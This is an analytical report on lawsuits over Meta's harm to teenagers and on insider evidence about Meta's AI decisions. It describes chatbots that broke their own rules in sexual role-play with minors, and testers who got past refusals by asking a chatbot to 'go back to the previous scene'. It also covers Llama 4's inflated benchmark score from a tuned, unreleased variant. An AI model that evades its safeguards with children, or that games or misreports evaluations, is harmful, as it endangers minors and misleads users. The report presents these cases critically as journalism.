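share of cases due to social media = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1)).

As an invented example, if 90% of children use social media and it raises their risk by 30%, then it accounts for 0.27 / 1.27, or about 21%, of cases. If half of that extra risk is there because unhappy children spend more time on their phones, the true increase is 15% and the share falls to about 12%. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much of the link is causal, which a survey taken at one time can't easily determine.

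Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey and checked his results against the medical literature. One of Meta's experts criticised the analysis, and three others testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including testimony from doctors and schools.

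That is a reasonable way to decide a lawsuit, where the question is which side has the better evidence. It doesn't settle the scientific dispute, in which researchers have often found weak links or none. Under New Mexico law, "a cause" also doesn't have to be the only cause or even the latest one.

The judge also found that Meta shared responsibility with Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. The state's own witness said criminals mostly used Snapchat for sextortion, in which they threaten to publish a victim's intimate pictures. Half of American teenagers used Instagram daily in 2024, compared with 73% for YouTube and 57% for TikTok.

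The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, which raised the total to $942 million. He also ordered five years of changes to the apps. According to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026), these include monthly limits on teenagers' use, tighter controls on adults who contact minors, and safeguards for AI chatbots. Meta must report publicly on its compliance twice a year.

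But he refused the state's request that Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). He also declined to require strict age verification, leaving that choice to the legislature, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The ruling therefore left in place Meta's ranking of posts by predicted engagement, the part of its design that Haugen criticised most.

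### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March, the day after the New Mexico verdict, a jury in Los Angeles decided a personal injury case against Meta and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had used their apps compulsively since she was six. She blamed features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters for her anxiety, depression and distress about her appearance. Her case was a bellwether, tried first to show how thousands of similar lawsuits may go. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

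The companies' lawyers questioned whether their apps had caused K.G.M.'s problems. The jury heard Meta's case from Zuckerberg, who controls the company and testified in person. After nine days of deliberation, the jury found for K.G.M. by ten votes to two. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case. According to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026), the jurors found that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users.

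Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) breaks down the $6 million award. Half was compensation, of which Meta owed $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000. The other half was punitive damages, because the jury found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression and fraud.

The punitive award is small, but it reveals more about Meta's leadership than the compensation does. California requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, a higher standard than for negligence. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must also have committed or approved the misconduct, or knowingly disregarded the danger from an unfit employee. The award therefore implies that jurors blamed someone senior, though the verdict does not identify Zuckerberg or any other executive.

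The verdict is weaker as evidence about teenagers in general. The jury decided what had happened to one woman who used two companies' apps from early childhood, and two jurors disagreed. Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" and that every case is different. The second point is fair, and it is why courts try several bellwether cases.

### The states' trial in Oakland

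The largest case grew out of an investigation that nearly every state attorney general had joined in 2021, according to Virginia Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta*. The states sued in October 2023 and the trial opened on 18 August 2026. They made three main claims:

- Meta deceived the public about the risks of Facebook and Instagram.
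- It used features that lead minors to use the apps compulsively.
- It collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which broke the federal children's privacy law, COPPA.

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey led the case and sought roughly $200 billion. Béjar testified on the second day. He criticised the culture Zuckerberg had created and said that Meta designed its apps to keep people engaged even when this could harm their mental health. If users step away from the product, he told the jury, "they are not going to make any money" (quoted in Maxwell, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*). That is broadly true of any business that depends on advertising. It explains why Meta might reject a safety feature, but does not establish whether it rejected a particular one for that reason.

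Another whistleblower and a psychologist also testified for the states. Mosseri testified briefly on 25 August and was due back the next day, the Daily Journal reports, but the two sides announced a settlement instead. Zuckerberg had been expected to testify later in the trial, and the states could then have asked him why he never answered Béjar's October 2021 email.

No jury in Oakland therefore had to choose between Béjar's account and those of Mosseri and Zuckerberg. The New Mexico case was a better test of his evidence. Meta could cross-examine him there too, the jury found against the company, and the judge relied on his testimony in the ruling. The jury and the judge did not necessarily accept everything he said.

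#### What Meta agreed to pay

Press reports put the settlement at $17 billion or $18 billion, and neither figure is guaranteed. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments listed in the agreement:

| Payment | Amount | Certain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten annual payments to the states | $11.66 billion | Yes |
| Further annual payments | $5.02 billion | Only if Meta's rivals join |
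| Older complaints about sharing users' data with outsiders | $0.46 billion | Yes |
| The states' legal costs | $0.075 billion | Yes |
| Total | $12.19 billion to $17.21 billion | |

The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not part of it, but Texas settled separately for about $1 billion. The Texas settlement probably explains why Meta gives a figure of $18 billion and why some reports count 48 states.

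Meta owes the further payments only if, within ten years, Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar time limits and age checks and the most profitable of them pay the states comparable sums. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, points out that Meta would otherwise be the only large platform with these restrictions, so it has a commercial reason to want its rivals to follow. But their joining would cost Meta $5 billion, which also gives it a reason to prefer that they don't.

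The sums are large, but Meta can afford them. Even the maximum is less than a tenth of what the four lead states wanted. The guaranteed annual payment of about $1.17 billion is 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

#### What Meta agreed to change

The main changes apply to users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram. California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them:

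- A limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift
- No notifications overnight or during school hours, unless a parent changes the setting
- Hidden counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- The option of a feed that doesn't use an algorithm to keep them scrolling
- A better way to report harmful content, with a response to 90% of reports within six hours
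- Stronger checks to find users under 18 and remove children under 13

Some of these directly address what the whistleblowers described. Hidden likes, which Meta tested in Project Daisy and then made optional, will now be the default for teenagers. This may achieve little, because the test found no change in well-being.

The deadline for answering reports addresses part of a problem that Béjar raised. By his figures, only 1% of users who had a bad experience reported the content. A fast reply would not help the other 99% unless the new system also persuades more of them to report. The agreement also requires Meta to respond to reports but not to remove the reported content.

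The age checks are more demanding because they come with error limits. Within a year, a commercial system may wrongly classify as adults no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds. An accredited outside tester must now check the method every year. Savage had complained that Meta cancelled a study of how to establish the real ages of people using its virtual reality headsets, but these changes are for Facebook and Instagram.

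The daily limit also excludes messages and any video of 22 minutes or more. Excluding these is sensible if the aim is to stop endless scrolling through short clips, but less so if it is to protect children from unwanted advances, which often come in private messages.

#### Admission, approval and monitoring

In the agreement, Meta denies the allegations and any liability, and other plaintiffs generally can't use the agreement as evidence against it. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that Meta would not have settled unless it felt "really exposed". She may well be right, but a company can fear a jury sympathetic to the plaintiffs and an enormous penalty without believing that it did wrong.

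Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on 26 August, the day the parties submitted it, after questioning the lawyers about its details. Her order made the settlement a court judgment, so Meta can't abandon the terms as it could a voluntary promise. The order also bars Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features. States outside the federal case had to get judgments from their own courts before Meta would pay them.

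An independent auditor with wide access to information will monitor Meta's compliance, report regularly and be able to take concerns to the attorneys general. This may be the most valuable term for the whistleblowers' purposes. Haugen, Béjar and Savage all described a company whose own staff decided what to measure and whose leaders decided what to publish, and the auditor can check some of those measurements. But the auditor's job is limited to monitoring the agreement and doesn't include publishing Meta's research on harm in general.

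By early December it was too soon to tell whether any of this worked. The settlement took effect on 27 August, and most of the product changes are due in late February 2027 or later. The time limits and night block last five years, or up to ten if Meta's rivals adopt them too.

Calvert lists several criticisms of the deal. Some critics say Meta is paying too little for a company of its size. Others worry that age checks will take away users' privacy and anonymity, or that the states used the settlement to obtain restrictions they could not constitutionally have passed as laws. The last objection is serious in principle, though Meta had good lawyers and accepted the terms voluntarily.

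### Appeals and remaining cases

Meta has said it will appeal both March verdicts and the New Mexico judge's ruling. No appeals court appears to have ruled on any of them by December 2026. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told ABA Journal that the companies had some strong grounds and that the verdicts "might be reduced or wiped away entirely".

The biggest legal question is whether a lawsuit over endless scrolling or recommendations is about the product's design or about what users post. If an appeals court decided it was about what users post, Section 230 could defeat the claim. The companies have also argued that choosing and arranging posts is an editorial decision protected by the First Amendment, according to The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026). Either argument could overturn a verdict even if the jury was right about the facts. Both are weaker against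 the finding that Meta misled the public, because that finding concerns what its executives said.

The settlement leaves thousands of suits by individuals and school districts in place, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). It also leaves open any criminal case and any claim that Meta misled its shareholders, as Haugen alleged in her complaints to the SEC.

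The trials were almost entirely about harm to young people on Facebook and Instagram. The table shows the status of the main allegations as of December 2026. Wynn-Williams's claims about China are among those that no court has tested, although internal documents support her account of the planning.

| Status | Allegation | Made by | Basis or gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by a jury | Meta misled the public about children's safety | Haugen, Béjar, New Mexico | New Mexico verdict; Meta says it will appeal |
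| Found by a jury | Meta knew its designs were dangerous and failed to warn users | K.G.M. | Los Angeles verdict on one woman's case; Meta says it will appeal |
| Found by a judge | Meta's public enforcement reports do not adequately disclose the risks to teenagers | Béjar, New Mexico | New Mexico ruling; Meta says it will appeal |
| Found by a judge | Meta's platforms contribute to poor mental health among young people | Haugen, New Mexico | Same ruling; scientists still disagree about cause |
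| Supported by documents | Meta ended research that pointed to harm | School districts | Project Mercury; Meta says the method was flawed |
| Supported by documents | Zuckerberg put engagement ahead of a wider fix to the news feed | Haugen | Stepanov's memo, which allows for a small loss |
| Supported by documents | Meta misled its Oversight Board about cross-check | Oversight Board | Meta conceded that its wording could mislead |
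| Supported in part | Lawyers told researchers to limit or remove findings | Sattizahn, Savage | District of Columbia privilege ruling; the deletion in Germany is untested |
| Settled without a finding | Meta collected young children's data without parents' consent | The states | Oakland settlement; Meta denies it |
| Never tested in court | Meta misled its investors | Haugen, Wynn-Williams | No public action by the SEC |
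| Never tested in court | Meta offered China users' data, built censorship tools and misled Congress about them | Wynn-Williams | Documents support the planning; nothing published shows that Meta handed over data |
| Never tested in court | Meta retaliated against staff who raised concerns | Baig, DeFriez, Sevedge | Baig's lawsuit is pending; Meta denies his claims |
| Never tested in court | Kaplan sexually harassed Wynn-Williams | Wynn-Williams | Meta says its own inquiry cleared him |

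## 2023 to 2026: Insider evidence on Meta's AI decisions

New Mexico's lawsuit over children's safety also revealed internal messages about Meta's AI chatbots. Insider evidence on the company's AI work is limited, and most of it comes from leaks, court files and former researchers. This evidence covers four decisions: what chatbots could say to minors, which version of a model to enter in a public ranking, whether to train on pirated books, and how much risk review to automate. Witnesses who spoke about Meta's social media products described a pattern in which staff warned of a problem, Zuckerberg decided, and the public heard something different. Some of the AI cases fit that pattern much better than others.

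### Chatbots and minors

Meta offers a general chatbot, Meta AI, and lets users create their own chatbot characters. Product staff hoped people would want help with holidays and homework. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), people mostly used the characters for companionship, often with romantic overtones.

#### The written rules

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Global News carried the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also let it praise a child's attractiveness, but not describe a child under 13 as sexually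 desirable. One example of an acceptable answer involved an eight-year-old, although Meta's apps have a minimum age of 13.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently.

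It seems unlikely that this was simply an error. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. They could have missed one bad example in 200 pages, but these passages contained a general permission, examples of it and a limit on it, so someone had thought about what to allow. In Meta's favour, the document said that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and no published evidence shows that Zuckerberg read it.

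#### Zuckerberg's part

The *Journal* traces the looser rules to Defcon, a hackers' conference, where in 2023 people competed to make different companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was much harder to provoke than its rivals', but more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta later exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

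The Express Tribune's *Love, lies, and AI*, another copy of Reuters' reporting, cites two current or former employees who said that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on their account, but a spokesman told the *Journal* that Zuckerberg had not resisted adding safeguards.

The New Mexico papers are better evidence than these recollections because employees wrote them at the time. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, quotes several of them. Zuckerberg wrote none of them, so the table also shows where each account of his views came from.

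| Date | Zuckerberg's reported position | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and stop adults from having romances with characters under 18 | An employee's message relaying his view |
| 20 February 2024 | Be "less restrictive than proposed", stress choice and "non-censorship", and allow adults racier conversations | A summary of a meeting |
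| March 2024 | No parental controls for switching the chatbots off | An employee repeating what managers said he had decided |
| Late 2024 | At first, no to limiting companion chatbots to older teenagers; later, yes to barring registered teenage accounts from characters that users had made | Employees and documents cited by the *Journal* |

Safety staff had objected in writing. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, who had defended the company's Instagram research before the Senate in 2021, agreed with him. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that teenagers would mainly use the companions for sexual conversations and asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for."

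Reuters reported in its headline that Zuckerberg had "blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors". Stone replied that the documents cited in the story contradicted this, because they showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) adds that a manager who claims to be relaying the chief executive's decision may be inventing it to get his own way.

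Stone has a point about the headline, but the documents don't contradict one another. Zuckerberg apparently ruled out explicit conversation, and romantic conversation need not be explicit. In March 2024 staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow for users under 18. The caution about hearsay matters most for the parental controls, where the only evidence is a colleague's account of what managers said.

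The *Journal*'s account of the later veto supports the same conclusion, but it isn't fully independent. Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who received Haugen's documents, worked on both the *Journal* and the Reuters stories and may have used some of the same sources. Zuckerberg probably wanted looser rules than his safety staff did, but it is less certain that he personally rejected parental controls.

#### The tests and Meta's changes

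Over several months, the *Journal* held hundreds of test conversations with the chatbots, some through accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta AI often refused sexual topics or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get around this by asking it to go back to the previous scene. Meta called the testing manipulative and said this kind of use was "hypothetical".

Such tests can't show how many teenagers had these conversations, so Meta's objection is fair on that point. But Meta's own testers had found the same weakness. One employee wrote that even if a user claimed to be 13, the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts". Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and didn't mention companionship or romantic role-play.

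Meta then tightened access in stages:

- In April 2025, after hearing the *Journal*'s findings, it stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play.
- In August it removed the passages that Reuters had asked about. Senator Edward Markey again urged it to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether.
- In October it extended a new PG-13 standard, borrowed from American film ratings, to teenagers' AI chats. Fortune (2025) reported that children's advocacy groups were sceptical.
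- In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it withdrew the AI characters from teenagers until it had built a new version.

Each of these steps came after bad publicity or just before a trial. But Zuckerberg approved the earlier ban on user-made characters because his own staff changed his mind, after lobbying him for months and enlisting more senior executives.

### Llama 4 and the public ranking

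On 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, Meta wrote that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking also known as Chatbot Arena. That score put it second, just behind a Google model.

LMArena works by voting. A user enters a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The scores are set so that, for models with scores A and B,

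chance that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. The score measures what voters like, and voters may like a friendly tone or neat formatting as much as a correct answer.

Meta sent LMArena a different version of Maverick from the one people could download, and said in the small print that it was "optimized for conversationality." *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (The Verge, 2025) quotes the independent researcher Simon Willison as saying, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

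LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and that the released version ranked only 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also tightened its policies.

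Meta broke no explicit rule, as The Verge notes, and it did disclose the experimental version. Its spokeswoman said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". But a reader of the announcement would naturally assume that the released model had received the score. Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, called the comparison "fake" in a post that VentureBeat quotes, though he thought the released model was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone.

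#### The 27 private versions

Meta had also privately tested 27 versions in a single month before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). LMArena let a few large developers do this and publish only the results they chose. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller competitor that had complained about how LMArena treated its models. However, they disclosed this, and they also criticized Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

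Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even when the versions are equally good. If chance moves each measured score by about 10 points in either direction (one standard deviation), the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. By the formula above, a 20-point lead gives only a 53% chance of winning, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a drop from second place to 32nd. Tuning the model to please voters probably mattered much more.

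#### What LeCun said

A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum. Its writer, who claimed to work in Meta's generative AI group, said leaders had suggested mixing test questions into Llama 4's training data so that the model would hit its targets. Nobody has verified the post. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran the group, answered that "we would never do that" and blamed the model's uneven quality on how other services had installed it in the first few days. Some of the early criticism may have been unfair, since one testing firm later raised its scores for Llama 4.

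Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company at the end of 2025. In a *Financial Times* interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta's own small print supports his claim for LMArena, but no published evidence supports it for other benchmarks. He did not say that anyone had trained on test questions.

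LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but by his own account he had hardly been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also starting a rival company based on his view that such models are a dead end. His statement is still useful because it contradicts his former employer's public position and he had defended Meta's AI work for years.

LeCun also said Zuckerberg "was really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved, then sidelined the whole generative AI group. If so, Zuckerberg had probably not approved the choice of models, or at least had not understood what it would mean. Windows Central reports that LeCun blamed the failure partly on Zuckerberg's pressure to develop AI faster. A chief executive's demand for speed can lead staff to present results too favourably even if he never asks them to, but in this case that is only LeCun's explanation.

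Fortune (2026) noted that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, it did not say how the model compared with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaving out the comparison avoids another inflated claim but gives customers less information.

### Pirated books

In July 2023 the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books without permission. Meta had downloaded millions of books and articles from Library Genesis (LibGen) and other "shadow libraries", websites that distribute pirated copies.

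In early 2025 a court unsealed messages in which Meta's staff discussed using pirated material. One engineer wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right." Another employee thought using pirated material should be beyond the company's ethical threshold. An internal memo warned that press coverage of a data set Meta knew to be pirated could weaken its position with regulators.

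The same papers record an "escalation to MZ", Zuckerberg's initials, after which the AI team had approval to use LibGen. This is the clearest documentary link between Zuckerberg and a disputed AI decision, but it is brief and doesn't show what staff told him or what he answered. In his deposition, he said he hadn't really heard of LibGen. The papers and his testimony could both be true if staff had asked him about using books in general, or if his deputies had dealt with the details. If he knew the books were pirated, his answer under oath was misleading.

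The approval came with precautions. A product director's email said that Meta would remove files clearly marked as pirated and would not disclose that it had used LibGen. When Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, it said that all the training data came from "publicly available sources". Few readers would take that phrase to include pirated books, although anyone could download LibGen's files.

#### The fair-use ruling

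Meta's defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria accepted this defence against the authors who had sued. He later clarified in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026) that Meta had won because the authors' lawyers produced no meaningful evidence that the copying harmed the market for their clients' books, not because training on protected books "actually is fair use".

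The ruling neither clears nor condemns Meta's conduct in general. The messages about piracy made little difference to the result. According to Ars Technica, Judge Chhabria described the law as "in flux" on whether bad faith matters to fair use.

The case continues because of how Meta got the books. It used BitTorrent, software that splits a file into pieces and normally sends pieces to other users while it is still collecting the rest. The authors say Meta therefore distributed their books as well as copying them. Their three claims stood as follows in early December 2026:

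| Claim | What the authors allege | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Meta copied books to train Llama | Meta won against the authors who sued, but the ruling does not bind others |
| Distribution | Meta uploaded parts of books while downloading them | Undecided |
| Contributory infringement | Those uploads helped other people make illegal copies | Undecided; the authors added it in April 2026 |

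Meta says fair use covers the distribution claim too. Chhabria let the authors add the third claim only "reluctantly", because they could have raised it in 2024. He accused their lawyers of being so intent on "bashing Meta" that they neglected their clients' interests, and said the lawyers had made false statements about how Meta handled its defence. His criticism is a reason to check the lawyers' descriptions of the internal messages against the messages themselves. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* lists the authors' next main brief as due on 11 December 2026 and the hearing as set for 25 February 2027.

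#### The publishers' lawsuit

In May 2026 five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow brought a separate case in New York, this time with Zuckerberg as a defendant. They allege that he "personally authorized and actively encouraged the infringement", according to Fortune (2026). Quartz (2026) reports their claim that Meta's engineers got the books through Anna's Archive, a search engine for shadow libraries. Meta promised to fight the suit aggressively. One of the publishers, Macmillan, was already in a dispute with Meta over *Careless People*, which it publishes.

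Batliner (2026), a lawyer's summary of the case, explains that the publishers focus on harm to their market, including the market for licences. Chhabria found evidence of such harm missing in the authors' case. The publishers also allege that Meta stripped out copyright information to hide where the text came from. If the case reaches discovery, it could reveal what Zuckerberg knew when staff escalated the decision to him.

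Other AI companies also used pirated books. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over its downloads from LibGen and a similar library. That doesn't excuse Meta, but it makes Meta's decision to use pirated books weaker evidence of anything particular to Zuckerberg's leadership.

### Automated risk review

Before Meta launches a new feature, it checks whether the feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread dangerous content. For years human reviewers did most of these reviews, and product teams generally needed their approval. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them.

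Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. Software then gives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Once the team confirms it has met those requirements, it can launch. People would no longer review every project by default, but would step in when a project raised new risks or the team asked for help.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the software's decisions. But the documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would create more risk. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, thought that simplifying reviews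 could be sensible but would make them worse if taken too far.

The 90% figure is a poor measure of safety on its own. Suppose Meta launches 1,000 features, 20 of them dangerous, and the software sends 100 to human reviewers. If those 100 include 18 of the dangerous features, two launch without a human check. If they include only ten, ten launch unchecked. Both systems are 90% automated, but the second misses five times as many dangerous features. Meta doesn't appear to have published what share of dangerous features its software fails to send to reviewers, so outsiders can't tell which of these systems its own resembles.

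Automation could also improve reviews. Tired reviewers with a long queue make mistakes, and software applies the same rules to every project. Automating trivial cases may also let experts examine the difficult ones more closely, provided Meta keeps enough experts. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was laying off staff in its risk organisation because automated checks had replaced some of their work. Meta said it was restructuring the team to reflect the maturity of its programme while keeping high standards of compliance.

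The virtual reality researchers Sattizahn and Savage say Meta added more human review to research that might embarrass it, yet a few years later the company was removing human review from products that might harm users. Different managers may have made the two decisions for different reasons, and nothing published shows that Zuckerberg personally made either.

### Accounts from the AI division

Most former AI staff who have spoken publicly complain about management, not about danger to the public. Former employees told Fortune (April 2025) that FAIR, the research laboratory LeCun founded, was "dying a slow death" as commercial teams took over. More than half of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper left within six months of its publication. LeCun, who was still at Meta, disagreed and called the change a new beginning.

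That July, Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who was leaving the Llama team, described a culture of fear in an internal essay. According to The Information, Blankevoort blamed frequent performance reviews and layoffs, and managers responded positively to the essay. Fear of losing their jobs might discourage staff from reporting safety problems, but Blankevoort did not claim that it had.

LeCun was more critical in his 2026 interview. He called Alexandr Wang, who had become his boss, "young" and "inexperienced" and said Wang had no research background, but added that he learns fast and "knows what he doesn't know". LeCun expected more people to leave. His criticism was partly personal, since he resented taking direction and disagreed with Wang's new recruits about the future of AI.

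By early December 2026, nobody from Wang's division appeared to have publicly accused Meta of hiding a dangerous test result or ignoring its own safety rules for advanced models. This is weak evidence that Meta had done neither, because the division was only about 18 months old and its staff had seen how Meta treated Wynn-Williams.

### How well the cases fit the alleged pattern

| Case | Did staff warn? | What did Zuckerberg decide? | What did the public hear? |
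| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | Yes, in writing | Looser rules than staff proposed, by others' accounts, with a limit on explicit chats for younger teenagers | A parents' guide that left out romantic role-play |
| Llama 4 | Only in an unverified anonymous post | Nothing shown; he was reportedly angry afterwards | A score from a version that nobody could download, with a partial disclosure |
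| Pirated books | Yes, in writing | Approval followed an "escalation" to him, with no record of his words | "Publicly available sources" |
| Risk review | Yes, according to NPR | Nothing shown | Automation for low-risk decisions only |

The chatbot and pirated-book cases fit the pattern best. In both, employees put their objections in writing before the press or a court became involved, the decision reached Zuckerberg, and Meta's public statements left out the embarrassing details. The evidence about Zuckerberg is weaker than in the news feed case, where Stepanov, a manager, described her own meeting with him in a memo.

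The Llama 4 episode fits the whistleblower accounts poorly. If LeCun is right, Zuckerberg was more misled by the results than responsible for them, and he punished the group that was responsible. That suggests a different weakness, in which staff under pressure send good news upward and the founder learns of a problem from outsiders. This would not be reassuring in a company where one person, whose decisions depend on what staff tell him, can overrule everyone else.

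All four cases became public because someone objected to what Meta had done. When safety staff win an argument internally, there is usually no leak or lawsuit, so published cases will make the leadership look worse than its full record would. For instance, Zuckerberg's change of mind on teenagers' access to user-made characters became known only through an article critical of him.

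## 2025 and 2026: Meta's superintelligence plans and who could overrule Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI work after the disappointing release of Llama 4. He set up Wang's division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in June 2025, and it released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Kahn (2026) reported that, by Meta's own tests, it was competitive with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on many tasks but did not surpass them across the board. More models followed that year:

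- In June, Muse Spark Contemplating, in which several AI agents work on one problem together
- In July, Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta also offered to outside developers
- In October, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta trained at Prometheus, a data centre that needs about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which announced the October models, called them "a major leap toward personal superintelligence". The models can carry details about a user from one conversation to the next, and they try other approaches when a task goes wrong. Meta plans to use Muse Wonder in Muse, its personal agent.

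In January 2026, Meta expected capital spending of at least $115 billion for the year. Lichtenberg notes that Meta has raised that minimum in every quarterly report since, to $135 billion by October. That is about two thirds of Meta's 2025 revenue.

### Zuckerberg's argument and Wang's warning

Zuckerberg first explained his aims in a July 2025 letter, "Personal Superintelligence". He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give it to everyone, while others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally and automate all valuable work. He turned this into a longer argument about power in *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026.

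Zuckerberg argues that because there is no single objective answer to how people should live, neither a superintelligence nor a small group of experts should decide what is best for humanity. He says that if everyone has a powerful AI, people can pursue their own aims, and he calls the resulting balance of power "the foundation of safety". He finds it "surprising" that AI developers talk so much about doom, and he objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. According to The Week's *Meta* (2026), a digest of press reactions, he suggested that officials work with companies on safety tests but warned that government intervention could give China the advantage.

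Zuckerberg is an awkward person to make this argument, because he alone controls Meta. Will Oremus of *The Atlantic*, quoted in The Week, wrote that a man who "single-handedly commands a $1.5 trillion tech giant" had emerged as a critic of corporate power. Two months before Muse Wonder came out, Dave Lee of Bloomberg wrote that Meta lacked an all-powerful closed model only because it had "failed to build a competitive one".

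The best reply is that controlling Meta doesn't let Zuckerberg decide what people do with AI if they can get something just as good from OpenAI, Google or a free Chinese model. A company with ordinary shareholders would also be dangerous if it were the only one with superintelligence. Founder control may even help with safety, since a chief executive whom nobody can dismiss can delay a product without risking his job. Wang says Meta held back the launch of Muse for months.

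This reply is convincing only if people don't depend on Meta for their AI. Anyone with a copy of Llama can keep using it whatever Meta decides. But Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, and it launched Muse Wonder through its own programming interface and coding tool, so it can change these models, raise their prices or withdraw them. Even if billions of people had agents that ran on Meta's computers, Zuckerberg would still control the company running them.

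Access may not be very equal either. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. He says the auction will guarantee "the lowest price possible", but when computing power is scarce, an auction gives it to whoever will pay most. Meta also planned to give Muse Wonder to subscribers first and later use it to develop specialised models for everyone else.

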